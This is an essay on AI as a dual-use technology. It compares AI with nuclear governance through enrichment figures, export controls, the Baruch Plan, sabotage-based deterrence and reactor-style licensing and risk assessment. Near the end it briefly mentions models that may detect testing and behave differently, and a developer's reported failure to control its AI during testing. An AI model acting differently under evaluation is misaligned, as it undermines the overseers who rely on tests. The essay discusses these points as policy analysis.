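# Dual-use comparisons for powerful AI, and the gap between what AI can do and how far the economy uses it

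## What does it mean to call AI a dual-use technology?

A dual-use technology can serve both ordinary or beneficial purposes and military or harmful ones. Uranium enrichment is the standard example, because the same machines can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. Many researchers, companies and governments now call artificial intelligence dual-use too. Some of the rules they propose for *frontier models*, the most capable general AI models at a given time, draw on how governments already handle nuclear material, encryption or dangerous viruses.

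Another claim often made in the same debates is that AI improves faster than firms and institutions learn to use it. The two claims tend to lead people towards different policies, because someone worried about a dangerous technology will usually want fewer people to have it, while someone worried about slow uptake will want more people to have it. How well the first worry fits AI depends a good deal on what "dual-use" means, and people use the term loosely.

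### Civilian or military, beneficial or harmful

The narrower meaning comes from export control law, which governs what goods may leave a country and who may receive them. *Dual use export controls*, EUR-Lex's summary of the European Union's regulation, defines dual-use items as those with both civil and military uses, including software and technology. The American definition, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 730*, is nearly the same but includes terrorism alongside military uses.

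Biologists needed a broader definition of dual use that covered misuse by anyone, whether or not a military was involved. The US National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), often called the Fink report, described a dilemma in which the same techniques serve "human betterment" and bioterrorism. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) traces the term to the US Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s and describes how it later expanded to cover almost any good technology with a harmful side use.

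The choice between the narrow and wide meanings affects how a technology is classified. Ukrainian drone makers build attack drones with Betaflight, a free, openly available flight-control program, so Betaflight is dual-use in the narrow sense. Whether this military use is harmful depends on one's view of Ukraine's war effort, and Righetti and Boulanin stress that military use is not automatically misuse. A program that imitates a particular person's voice is dual-use in the wide sense because fraudsters can do a lot of damage with it, even if no army ever uses it.

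The wide sense of "dual-use" has no obvious limit. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, give the example of the kitchen knife, which every household needs and which features in at least half of knife crimes, though nobody blames the manufacturer. They suggest counting a technology as dual-use only if it has a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malicious or negligent use. This test excludes the knife, and it turns disagreements about whether AI is dual-use into disagreements about the evidence for how much harm a given model could do.

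Laws don't fully separate the two meanings. The EU regulation defines dual-use in terms of civil and military uses, but it also requires permission to export surveillance software that a government is likely to use for internal repression. The dilemma can also remain after the label is dropped. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) replaced its policies on "dual use research of concern" with one on "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous. Reviewers must still weigh possible medical benefits against possible harm.

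### The enrichment example

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 4 or 5% uranium-235, while bomb designers want 90% or more. To raise the share of uranium-235, a plant spins uranium gas in long chains of centrifuges. Each centrifuge pushes a little more of the heavier isotope to the outside. The plant passes the enriched gas to the next centrifuges in the chain and eventually discards the depleted remainder, called the *tails*.

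Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). Suppose the plant turns a mass *F* of feed into a mass *P* of product and a mass *T* of tails, with uranium-235 fractions x_f, x_p and x_t. Since no uranium disappears along the way,

F/P = (x_p − x_t) / (x_f − x_t), and T = F − P.

The separative work is then

SWU = P·V(x_p) + T·V(x_t) − F·V(x_f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

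Take natural uranium at 0.711%, tails at 0.3%, and a target of 1 kg at 90%. The first equation gives about 218 kg of feed and 217 kg of tails. Putting those into the second gives about 193 SWU. The same equations show how much of that work the plant has already done at each stage on the way:

| Stage | Uranium-235 | Uranium still in process | Work done so far | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
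| Natural uranium | 0.711% | 218 kg | 0 SWU | 0% |
| Reactor fuel | 4% | 24 kg | 128 SWU | 66% |
| Threshold of "highly enriched" | 20% | 4.6 kg | 174 SWU | 90% |
| Weapons material | 90% | 1 kg | 193 SWU | 100% |

Nearly all the work of enrichment is removing uranium-238. As the third column shows, by the time the material is fit for a reactor, at 4%, the plant has already removed 194 of the 217 kg it must remove to reach 90%. Most people find this surprising because 4% looks much closer to zero than to 90%.

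The exact shares depend on the starting assumptions. The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, published in May 2026, uses reactor fuel at 5% and a target of 93%, and finds 71% of the work done at the fuel stage. At 60%, the highest level Iran is known to have reached, the figure is 97%. Holdren also puts the point in machines. About 2,900 modern commercial centrifuges can supply one large power reactor, and the same 2,900 could do the enrichment for something like 15 to 30 bombs a year. (Enrichment isn't the whole job: estimates of the time Iran would need to build weapons from finished material run from a month to a year.)

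So one plant can serve either purpose, depending on how long the operators keep enriching the uranium and where the product goes. Inspectors can check both. According to a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2026), the agency's checks should provide assurance that no declared material has left peaceful use and that no undeclared production has taken place at a declared site. That assurance depends on access. A later IAEA report (2026) recounts a January 2026 letter in which the agency warned Iran that, without declarations and access, it could not conclude that no material had been diverted. Based on Holdren's figures, Iran's 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60% needed only about 1,500 SWU more to reach 93%, or about nine days of work at the low estimate of Iran's capacity before the strikes of June 2025.

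### The same weights for every purpose

An AI model has no counterpart to those last nine days. A modern model consists of a very long list of numbers, its *weights*, and a fairly short program that combines them with whatever the user types in. Developers produce the weights by *training*. For a language model, this means having it predict the next piece of a text, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeating this across an enormous amount of text. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. If the developer lets anyone download the weights, it is an *open-weight model*. Otherwise, users normally send their requests to the company's servers and never hold the weights.

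The same AI model can write a wedding speech or a fraudulent email without modification, depending on the request. But the request does not always reveal the user's purpose. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) gives the example of systems that search software for security flaws, which are useful to both attackers and defenders. An engineer who wants to fix a flaw and a thief who wants to exploit it can type the same words and get the same answer. An inspector can measure whether a uranium sample is enriched to 4% or 60%, but cannot determine what someone does with a model by measuring its weights.

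Grinbaum and Adomaitis therefore locate the potential for misuse in the model itself, even when the user is unaware of it. That seems right, with two qualifications. Developers can train a model to refuse some requests and can block others on their own servers, although a person who has downloaded the weights can bypass the blocking and often remove the refusals by retraining the model. Misuse may also require difficult physical steps after the model has answered, such as producing a pathogen from a recipe.

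What a model can do when somebody tests it, whether or not anybody uses it for that, is its *capability*. Capability is awkward to write into law because no one knows it for certain until the model exists, so lawmakers often reach for *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training. For language models a common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens),

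where a token is a word or a fragment of one. With 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens, that comes to about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer can work this out in advance, which is its great attraction. But it measures what went into a model, and better training methods can get more capability out of the same number of operations.

### Dual-use and general-purpose

Brundage and colleagues applied both meanings of dual-use to AI, the civilian-military one and the beneficial-harmful one, and added that AI is dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is". That comparison is a reason to be careful with the label. If AI is dual-use because intelligence is, the label applies to a spam filter as much as to a frontier model, and doesn't help a regulator decide which to worry about. AI is hard to classify largely because of its breadth, and there is a different term for that.

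Economists call a technology *general-purpose* when it spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in many industries. Electricity is the usual example. A general-purpose technology need not be dual-use in any military sense that matters. Armies use electric light much as offices do, and buying light bulbs doesn't bring a country closer to a weapon. A technology can also be dual-use without being general-purpose. Enrichment centrifuges, for example, are highly dual-use, but all they do is separate isotopes.

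*Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) argues that AI is unusual in combining wide spread with the potential for substantial destruction. It contrasts AI with railways, which spread everywhere but had no destructive potential, and with nuclear technology, which is hugely destructive but has stayed relatively secure under government control. The railway comparison is somewhat oversimplified, since many armies used trains to go to war. The nuclear comparison is more useful because it separates how much damage a technology can do from how many people have it, a distinction the term "dual-use" obscures. AI's breadth is hardly in dispute, but its destructive potential varies between models and has to be shown for each one.

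*Adoption* is a person's or firm's decision to use a technology. *Diffusion* is the technology's spread through an economy, including the changes in work and organisation that make it useful. For example, a model that reads X-rays accurately in a test has a capability, and a hospital that buys the model has adopted it. Diffusion also includes hospitals working out who checks the model's readings and who is liable when it misses a tumour. The *capability gap*, which OpenAI calls "capability overhang", is the difference between what AI systems can do and what people and firms use them for.

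Security researchers often use "diffusion" to mean the spread of software and know-how to new holders, rather than adoption across the economy. Brundage and colleagues used it in this sense when they wrote that AI developments lend themselves to rapid diffusion, and noted that others reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks. A technology can spread quickly in this way while the economy adopts it slowly. A dangerous capability may matter even if only one capable attacker uses it, whereas raising national productivity requires adoption by a great many firms.

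### How export controls work

Taken literally, "both civil and military uses" would cover boots and bread, so export control law uses lists to narrow the definition. An *export control* is a rule that requires government permission, called a *licence*, before an item or know-how goes to foreign places or persons. A *control list* sets out which items need a licence, often by exact technical specification.

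In the United States, the main rules for dual-use goods are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. An exporter looks the item up on the Commerce Control List, then checks a chart of countries to see whether that kind of item needs a licence for its destination. If it does, the exporter must apply to the Bureau unless one of several standing exceptions applies. Separate requirements cover dangerous end uses and end users, and embargoed countries such as Cuba, where virtually everything needs a licence. Most trade requires no application. The regulations also cover purely civilian items and even some exclusively military ones.

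Export controls also cover more than physical goods. If an engineer in California demonstrates controlled technology to a foreign national in the same room, or explains it aloud, the law treats that as an export. Sending non-public data electronically to someone abroad is also an export.

Export controls work badly if a buyer can get the same goods from another country, so governments coordinate their lists of controlled items. The main forum for conventional arms and dual-use goods is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began work in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, a Cold War body of 17 states. According to its *About Us* page, it now has 42 participating states and two lists, one of munitions and one of dual-use goods and technologies. The dual-use list covers items from special materials to electronics, computers and aerospace. Each state puts the lists into its own law and decides for itself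 whether to allow a given sale. The members include Russia and Ukraine but not China, and any member can block an addition because changes to the lists need consensus.

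## How far does the comparison with nuclear technology hold?

People who compare AI with nuclear technology may have different things in mind, and these lead to quite different policies. If AI is like a nuclear weapon, rival states need a way to deter each other. If it is like the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that produced the first atomic bombs in 1945, a government should spend heavily to develop powerful AI first and keep the results to itself. If it is like enriched uranium, an international agency should check what people do with it, as the IAEA does for nuclear material.

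Each version has prominent supporters. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes a 2024 recommendation to the US Congress for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* (Röhrlich) recalls that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the IAEA as a precedent in testimony to the US Senate in May 2023. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has backed a similar agency for AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence modelled on deterrence between nuclear powers. A country would struggle to follow all of this advice at once, because international inspectors would want to see the work that a secret national project is meant to hide.

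*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) applies the nuclear comparison only to risk, because some AI failures could be catastrophic and irreversible. It compares AI's transformation of work to the Industrial Revolution, and it sees continuity with the last fifty years of computing, in which each new wave reached more users while a few large firms kept control of production. On this view, ordinary standards, audits and liability can handle most uses of AI, and stricter controls can deal with the extreme ones. This division is sensible in principle, but the same model often serves both ordinary and extreme uses, so strict controls on the model affect everyone who uses it.

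### What researchers take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI governance. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science, a preprint archive and the open web, pairing "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control", "IAEA" and "atoms for peace". She then checked the reference lists of the works she selected. She included only works that were mainly about AI risk or governance, engaged substantively with a nuclear case or theory, and made a recommendation.

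The works fall into four problem areas:

- **The early years of a transformative technology.** Toby Ord, for example, documents how Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project. He concludes that an AI developer shouldn't put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will preserve its lead.
- **International security and strategy.** Most of these scholars reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI isn't a particular weapon. Stafford and colleagues model a "technology race" instead, and find that investing in safety can paradoxically increase the risk, by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.
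- **International institutions and agreements.** The IAEA is a frequent model here, and a frequently criticised one.
- **Safety regulation within a country.** Here researchers look to reactor licensing, aviation and other high-risk industries, and they are fairly optimistic.

Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. It provides concepts, such as deterrence and strategic stability, and warnings about policies that failed. It also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. However, the finding partly reflects how Hatz chose the works, because the selection would have excluded an author who studied nuclear history, found nothing usable and recommended nothing.

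### Comparing the two, feature by feature

Both technologies depend on scarce inputs. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes nuclear energy as a well-defined set of techniques that use specific materials, unevenly spread around the world. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that AI has no equivalent to these materials. Advanced chips come closest, they say, but smugglers have moved them into China in large numbers, and Chinese manufacturers may eventually catch up. Uranium ore, however, turned out to be fairly common, and the scarcer input is the plant to enrich it, which most countries lack. Nuclear controls therefore also depend on industrial equipment, and in that respect chips are a better counterpart to uranium than Horowitz and Kahn allow. But chip controls have excluded far fewer people than nuclear controls have.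 In 2026 the best Chinese models were only some months behind the leading American ones.

Nuclear technology is also easier to detect, though people tend to overstate this. In 1949 American and British weather aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive debris from the first Soviet bomb test. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that nothing is likely to do the same job for the first superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. But the filters only picked up an explosion, and by then the Soviet programme had succeeded, to the surprise of most American planners. Nuclear inspectors also still depend on being let in, as the IAEA's warning to Iran in January 2026 showed. Mauricio Baker, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, thinks inspectors could manage the detection problem for AI if they concentrated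 on chips and other hardware. Hardware inspections could reveal how much training is possible, but not what the resulting model can do.

AI and nuclear technology differ much more in how easily they can be copied. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that moving reactors, centrifuges and scientists across a border is a big operation that intelligence agencies tend to notice. Anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them onto a drive. The nearest nuclear parallel is perhaps the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of the Manhattan Project that the US government published days after bombing Hiroshima. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. Even so, the Soviet Union needed uranium, factories and four more years to build a bomb, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights already has the finished product.

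Klyman and Piliero see a hard line between *civil and military use* of nuclear technology, since a country can run power stations on imported fuel without ever enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, disagrees that the technology itself determines this line. Most proliferation crises, she writes, were disputes about where to draw it. The enrichment figures support her view, since making reactor fuel is already most of the work of making bomb material. But states can write an agreement around a level of enrichment, and nothing measurable in an AI model's weights could serve the same purpose.

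States controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private developers lead in AI. In 2023, by Klyman and Piliero's count, companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. Gibbons, writing in September 2026, still describes the heads of a few companies as the people who decide whether to release the most powerful models. This is a difficulty for proposals to create an AI equivalent of the IAEA, because the IAEA deals with governments. *Silicon Sovereigns* notes that international organisations are often ill-suited to direct participation by companies and sometimes strongly opposed to it.

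People also disagree more about the danger of AI than they did about the danger of the atomic bomb. After Hiroshima, nobody could doubt what the bomb did to a city. The fears Gibbons lists for AI range from biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure to market manipulation and false information, and people who worry about one of these often don't worry about another. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* compares AI more to nuclear winter, whose effects are slow and uncertain, than to a nuclear strike. But even in 1945, people who agreed about what the bomb did didn't necessarily agree about who should have it. Röhrlich notes that several leading figures of the early nuclear age thought it would spread whatever they did.

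Finally, AI *changes faster* than nuclear technology did. Seven years passed between the first atomic bomb and the first hydrogen bomb, whereas in 2026 the leading AI companies release new models every few months. The IAEA began work in 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima. If an AI agency took that long to set up, it would be inspecting a very different technology from the one its founders had in mind. Makrehchi concludes that AI rules must work at "software speed" and that treaties may be too slow.

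### What the critics conclude

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that building one nuclear weapon, even a crude one, changes a country's position in the world, and that later improvements matter much less. AI is more like the combustion engine, because its value to a country depends on how good it is and how widely the country uses it. Non-proliferation works by preventing countries from crossing a line, and AI has no obvious line to cross. They allow that superintelligence might create one by giving whoever builds it first a lasting advantage, but they consider this unproven.

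This seems right about national power but is less convincing about misuse, where a threshold could matter a great deal. If a model could guide a small group through making a dangerous pathogen, the release of its weights would be the event that mattered most, however much better the next model was. Horowitz and Kahn reply that such risks may be hypothetical, and that training more physicists also makes it easier for countries to build weapons, yet nobody regulates physics degrees like weapons. But anyone could download a model's weights in hours, whereas each new physicist takes years to train.

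The critics prefer other models. Horowitz and Kahn suggest bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, and worry that pursuing an IAEA for AI would divert effort from more practical schemes. Klyman and Piliero want agreements that restrict behaviour rather than technology, like the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies agreed not to manoeuvre their ships dangerously close to each other. They do take one idea from nuclear history. The United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology of *permissive action links*, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon, and they think rivals could share safety technology for AI in the same way.

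Gibbons thinks three parts of the comparison have had too little scrutiny: who has the authority to act, safety, and the Manhattan Project. She finds the comparison partly helpful on authority. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, a power that members of Congress have already proposed limiting, and the head of an AI company can decide more or less alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But a launch kills people within the hour, whereas a released model does harm only if other people misuse it, and nuclear policymakers have no experience of releasing a powerful capability to the public.

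Safety is harder to compare. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, expect accidents with nuclear weapons to be easier to manage than accidents with AI, because a bomb doesn't adapt or act on its own. The Manhattan Project's scientists also worked in isolation for a single government, whereas competing companies developed modern AI and published much of their research. A government could still start a secret AI project, but it would be entering a competition that is already public.

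Hatz replies to the critics that differences can also be instructive, because if a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, it is useful to know that and to know why. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives little support to people who want to copy nuclear institutions. Those people are the critics' main target, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Politicians who call for a new Manhattan Project don't usually mean it as a warning either. The historian Adam Tooze makes a related complaint in *Against historic normalization* (2026) that people turn to historical comparisons in uncertain times because the stories have reassuring endings, and that in the nuclear story the world managed the arms race and survived.

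Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, argues that an international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that could do serious, widespread harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and relies on physical assets that others can monitor. Training a frontier model could meet all three conditions, but a model that people have already downloaded and can run on modest hardware fails at least one, even if it is dangerous.

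### The Baruch Plan

The best-known attempt to put nuclear technology under international control failed within a year. In March 1946 a group of experts that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a plan for the US State Department. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and carry out all "dangerous" nuclear work. Countries could still run power stations, using material the authority supplied. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would gain too much if the arrangement collapsed.

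President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present an American plan to the United Nations. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005, Carnegie Endowment). He had made the plan considerably tougher. Under his version, no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The Soviet Union would have to open its nuclear resources to a survey at the start, while the United States would begin giving up its bombs only once the controls were in place. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries destroy all their atomic weapons within three months, before controls were in place, and keep the veto. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

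Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, explained the Soviet objection by comparing the negotiations to a card game. The Soviet Union held only two cards: the Americans didn't know about its research or its uranium. Baruch was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe think that even if the steps had come in a fairer order, any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed so much of the Soviet Union that its leaders would have seen it as a threat. They call this the trade-off between transparency and security.

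Neither side had much real desire for a deal, either. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, doubted that Soviet industry could match it. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each probably enough to produce it.

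*The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) explains that planners in 1946 believed uranium was rare enough for one authority to control, but by the 1950s geologists had found plenty of it. The experts also hoped to "denature" reactor fuel so that nobody could use it in a weapon, which turned out to be impossible. An AI treaty built around the current shortage of advanced chips would similarly depend on that shortage lasting.

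According to Hatz's review, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, draw the lesson that rivals won't see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. This looks true but incomplete, because if Stalin was set on having a bomb, a fairer plan would probably have failed as well. Their point about timing is stronger. They argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and both wanted to stop other countries getting the bomb. They see no similar shared interest between the major AI powers yet.

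Zaidi and Dafoe draw a more hopeful lesson from the same events. A proposal that would normally sound naive became official American policy because the bomb was shocking and the war had discredited ordinary politics. They warn that such support can be shallow and short-lived, and that a single historical case can't show what would happen next time.

Later and weaker arrangements did better. The IAEA, which grew out of President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, took on part of the authority's role but not its ownership of mines and plants. The programme offered nuclear know-how in return for a promise not to build weapons. Summerscales lists France, India and Pakistan among the countries that received help and later built weapons anyway, which counts against schemes that would share AI on the same terms. Still, nuclear weapons spread more slowly than many people feared. Asterisk's *The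 Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* says that Robert McNamara, as US defence secretary, thought eight more countries might have the bomb by 1973, with many others to follow. Nine countries have it today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty can't be the only reason, since it had no effective verification in its early years and, as the same essay points out, France and China at first refused to join.

### Deterrence by sabotage

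Hendrycks and colleagues borrow from the later Cold War, when each superpower held back because the other could destroy it in return. Under *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), a state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so it wouldn't try. The main objection is that the rivals would have to know how far the project had got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a country could miss the signs of a breakthrough, or mistake normal work for a threat and attack without cause. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* similarly argues that the scheme as first proposed is unlikely to be effective or stable. It would need a recognisable level of progress that rivals could detect while they could still stop the project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence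 Is Our Best Option*, answer that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that agreed measures could make those threats less dangerous. They may be right about how states would behave, but the threats would deter reliably only if each side could follow the other's progress. Nuclear deterrence could survive the surprise of the 1949 Soviet atomic test because a country can threaten to retaliate after its rival has the bomb, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds.

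## What would it mean to regulate AI like a nuclear power plant?

A government can make its own nuclear power plants safer without a treaty or a rival country's consent. To do so, it needs a regulator that can refuse a licence, and several people have suggested a similar regulator for AI.

The best-known discussion of the idea took place at a US Senate hearing in May 2023. Senator Lindsey Graham raised it first, pointing out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). He asked Sam Altman whether AI tools should need licences too, and Altman said yes. Much later in the hearing, according to the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Senator Peter Welch compared building an AI system with building a reactor and said that both should need a licence. Altman answered, "I think it's a great analogy."

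Two years later Altman had changed his position. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reports that he told senators it would be "disastrous" if models needed government approval in advance. The hearing was mostly about winning a race against China (Fortune, 2025), and Altman warned that ill-considered rules could slow American companies down.

David Robinson revived the comparison in October 2026, when he left OpenAI after writing the safety reports for 12 of its launches. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that the company had succeeded by trial and error, and that the errors were becoming too dangerous. He said AI companies should learn from nuclear plants how to plan slowly and keep several backups. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).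 OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that Robinson blames the company's culture rather than a missing rule. The headline of Chen's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (2026) instead presents the nuclear comparison as a demand for regulation. A company could adopt the habits of a well-run nuclear plant without a new law, and it might not adopt them even if a law required it to have a license.

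### How a reactor gets its licence, and keeps it

In the United States, a company traditionally applies first for a permit to build a nuclear plant, submitting a preliminary analysis of how the plant could fail. It later applies for a licence to operate the plant, submitting a final analysis. Since 1989, companies have also been able to apply for both together. The first operating licence lasts up to 40 years, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a plant to shut down at any time.

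The AI equivalents would be permission to train a model and permission to release it. A licence required only for release would come too late to prevent some of the failures that worry Robinson, who cites OpenAI's failure to control its AI during testing.

A regulator would also have to decide which models need a licence. A reactor is easy to recognise, but an AI model that needs a licence may look much like one that doesn't. Altman told the Senate that the easiest line to draw was an amount of training compute. He preferred a threshold based on capability, and suggested licensing models that can manipulate people's beliefs or help create novel biological agents. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, wanted to regulate particular uses of AI instead.

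*The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy* (Kamel, 2024) explains that a compute threshold is awkward because nuclear inspectors work with fixed amounts, such as 8 kg of plutonium, whereas the equivalent amount of compute keeps changing. Still, the two kinds of threshold could fit the two licences fairly well, with planned compute deciding who needs the first and tests of the finished model deciding who gets the second.

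Reactor designers also rely on *defence in depth*, which means putting several barriers between a fault and the public. Ceramic fuel pellets hold in most of the radioactive material, and the pellets sit in metal tubes inside a thick steel vessel, which is itself inside a containment building. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about half of one reactor's core melted, but the outer barriers kept nearly all the radioactivity inside.

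AI developers can build layers of protection too. They can train models to refuse harmful requests, filter what users type, monitor the answers and limit what a model can reach on the internet. But these layers may share weaknesses. If a company uses one model to check another and trained both on similar data, a trick that works on one could also work on the other. Few of these layers still work once people have downloaded a model's weights, and a regulator who withdraws the model's licence can't recall those copies.

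Once a reactor is running, the NRC keeps *resident inspectors* at the site. They have offices there, can walk around unannounced, and move to another plant after some years so that they don't get too close to the staff. Operators must report the most serious events within hours and send a written account within 60 days. Regulators could copy these arrangements for AI fairly directly by giving government staff access to unreleased models and requiring incident reports. Some new AI laws already require such reports.

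The inspectors would need to understand the AI systems they were inspecting. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the 2023 hearing, warned that companies would "run circles around" an agency without enough money and scientific expertise. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, supported licensing but worried about *regulatory capture*, in which an industry comes to control its regulator. He thought heavy rules might keep out small companies while doing little to improve safety.

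### Putting a number on a meltdown

Reactor regulators ask how often a plant is likely to fail, not whether it is perfectly safe. The usual method for estimating this is *probabilistic risk assessment*. Analysts start with something that could go wrong, such as a storm that cuts the plant off from the electricity grid. They list the systems that should respond and estimate how often each one fails, using the records of many similar pumps, valves and generators. Then they work out the probability of each sequence of events that ends with a damaged core and add those probabilities together.

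Take a simplified plant with invented figures. It loses grid power once in 20 years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50. If it loses all three, the core overheats. Assuming the generators fail independently, the rate of core damage is

0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00002 a year, or once in 50,000 years.

Now suppose that, one time in 100, whatever cut the grid power also disables both generators. The rate becomes

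0.05 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 × 0.02) ≈ 0.0005 a year, or once in about 1,900 years.

A small chance that the failures share a cause makes the plant 26 times more dangerous. Something like this happened at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011, when an earthquake cut off grid power and the resulting tsunami flooded most of the backup generators.

A common target for existing reactors is no more than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. The world has about 440 power reactors. If every one of them only just met the target, the expected number of cases would be

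440 × 1/10,000 = 0.044 a year, or one in about 23 years.

This is an average, so two could come close together. If the cases were independent, the chance of at least one in any decade would be about 36%. Many people would probably find that surprisingly high for an industry that meets its safety target. But a damaged core doesn't always harm the public, as Three Mile Island showed, and regulators set stricter targets for large releases of radiation.

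The record is somewhat worse than the target. Power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Not counting several smaller accidents at early reactors, five cores have been severely damaged: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, or one per 6,700 if Fukushima counts as one event.

The estimates have a mixed history. The first big assessment, the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, gave very low odds of a serious accident. Reviewers found that it had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. It involved a small leak and human mistakes, which the study had found contributed more to the danger than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had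 concentrated on. The study therefore helped engineers identify which risks to examine, even though its overall estimates were unreliable.

### Why nobody can calculate the same number for a frontier model

Testing a model many times and counting the failures gives only limited evidence that it is safe. If a tester runs *n* independent trials and sees no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. So 30,000 trials without a failure would show that the rate was below about 1 in 10,000. But if a service handles a billion requests a day, that rate would still allow 100,000 failures every day. The rule also assumes that real requests resemble the test, and people who want to misuse a model will look for requests that the testers didn't think of.

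Nuclear engineers can't test a reactor for 30,000 years, so they estimate its risk by breaking the plant into parts whose failure rates they know. A frontier model's weights aren't separate components with known functions, and researchers can't yet add up the ways they might fail together. This seems to me the most serious obstacle to assessing AI risk the way engineers assess nuclear risk.

People also disagree about which AI failures should count, whereas engineers agree on what a damaged core is. It isn't clear what would replace the reactor-year, since one model may run as thousands of copies at once. A good record for one model is only weak evidence about the next. Some models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

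Developers can still measure narrower things, such as how often a known trick works on a model. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has argued for going further. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* recounts that he called the wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices one of the "dumbest mistakes" a group of smart people had made. He imagined hundreds of pages setting out how an AI system should behave in different applications and how much error is acceptable. This looks achievable for a system that reads X-rays, but it is much harder for a general model because users keep finding applications that those pages don't cover.

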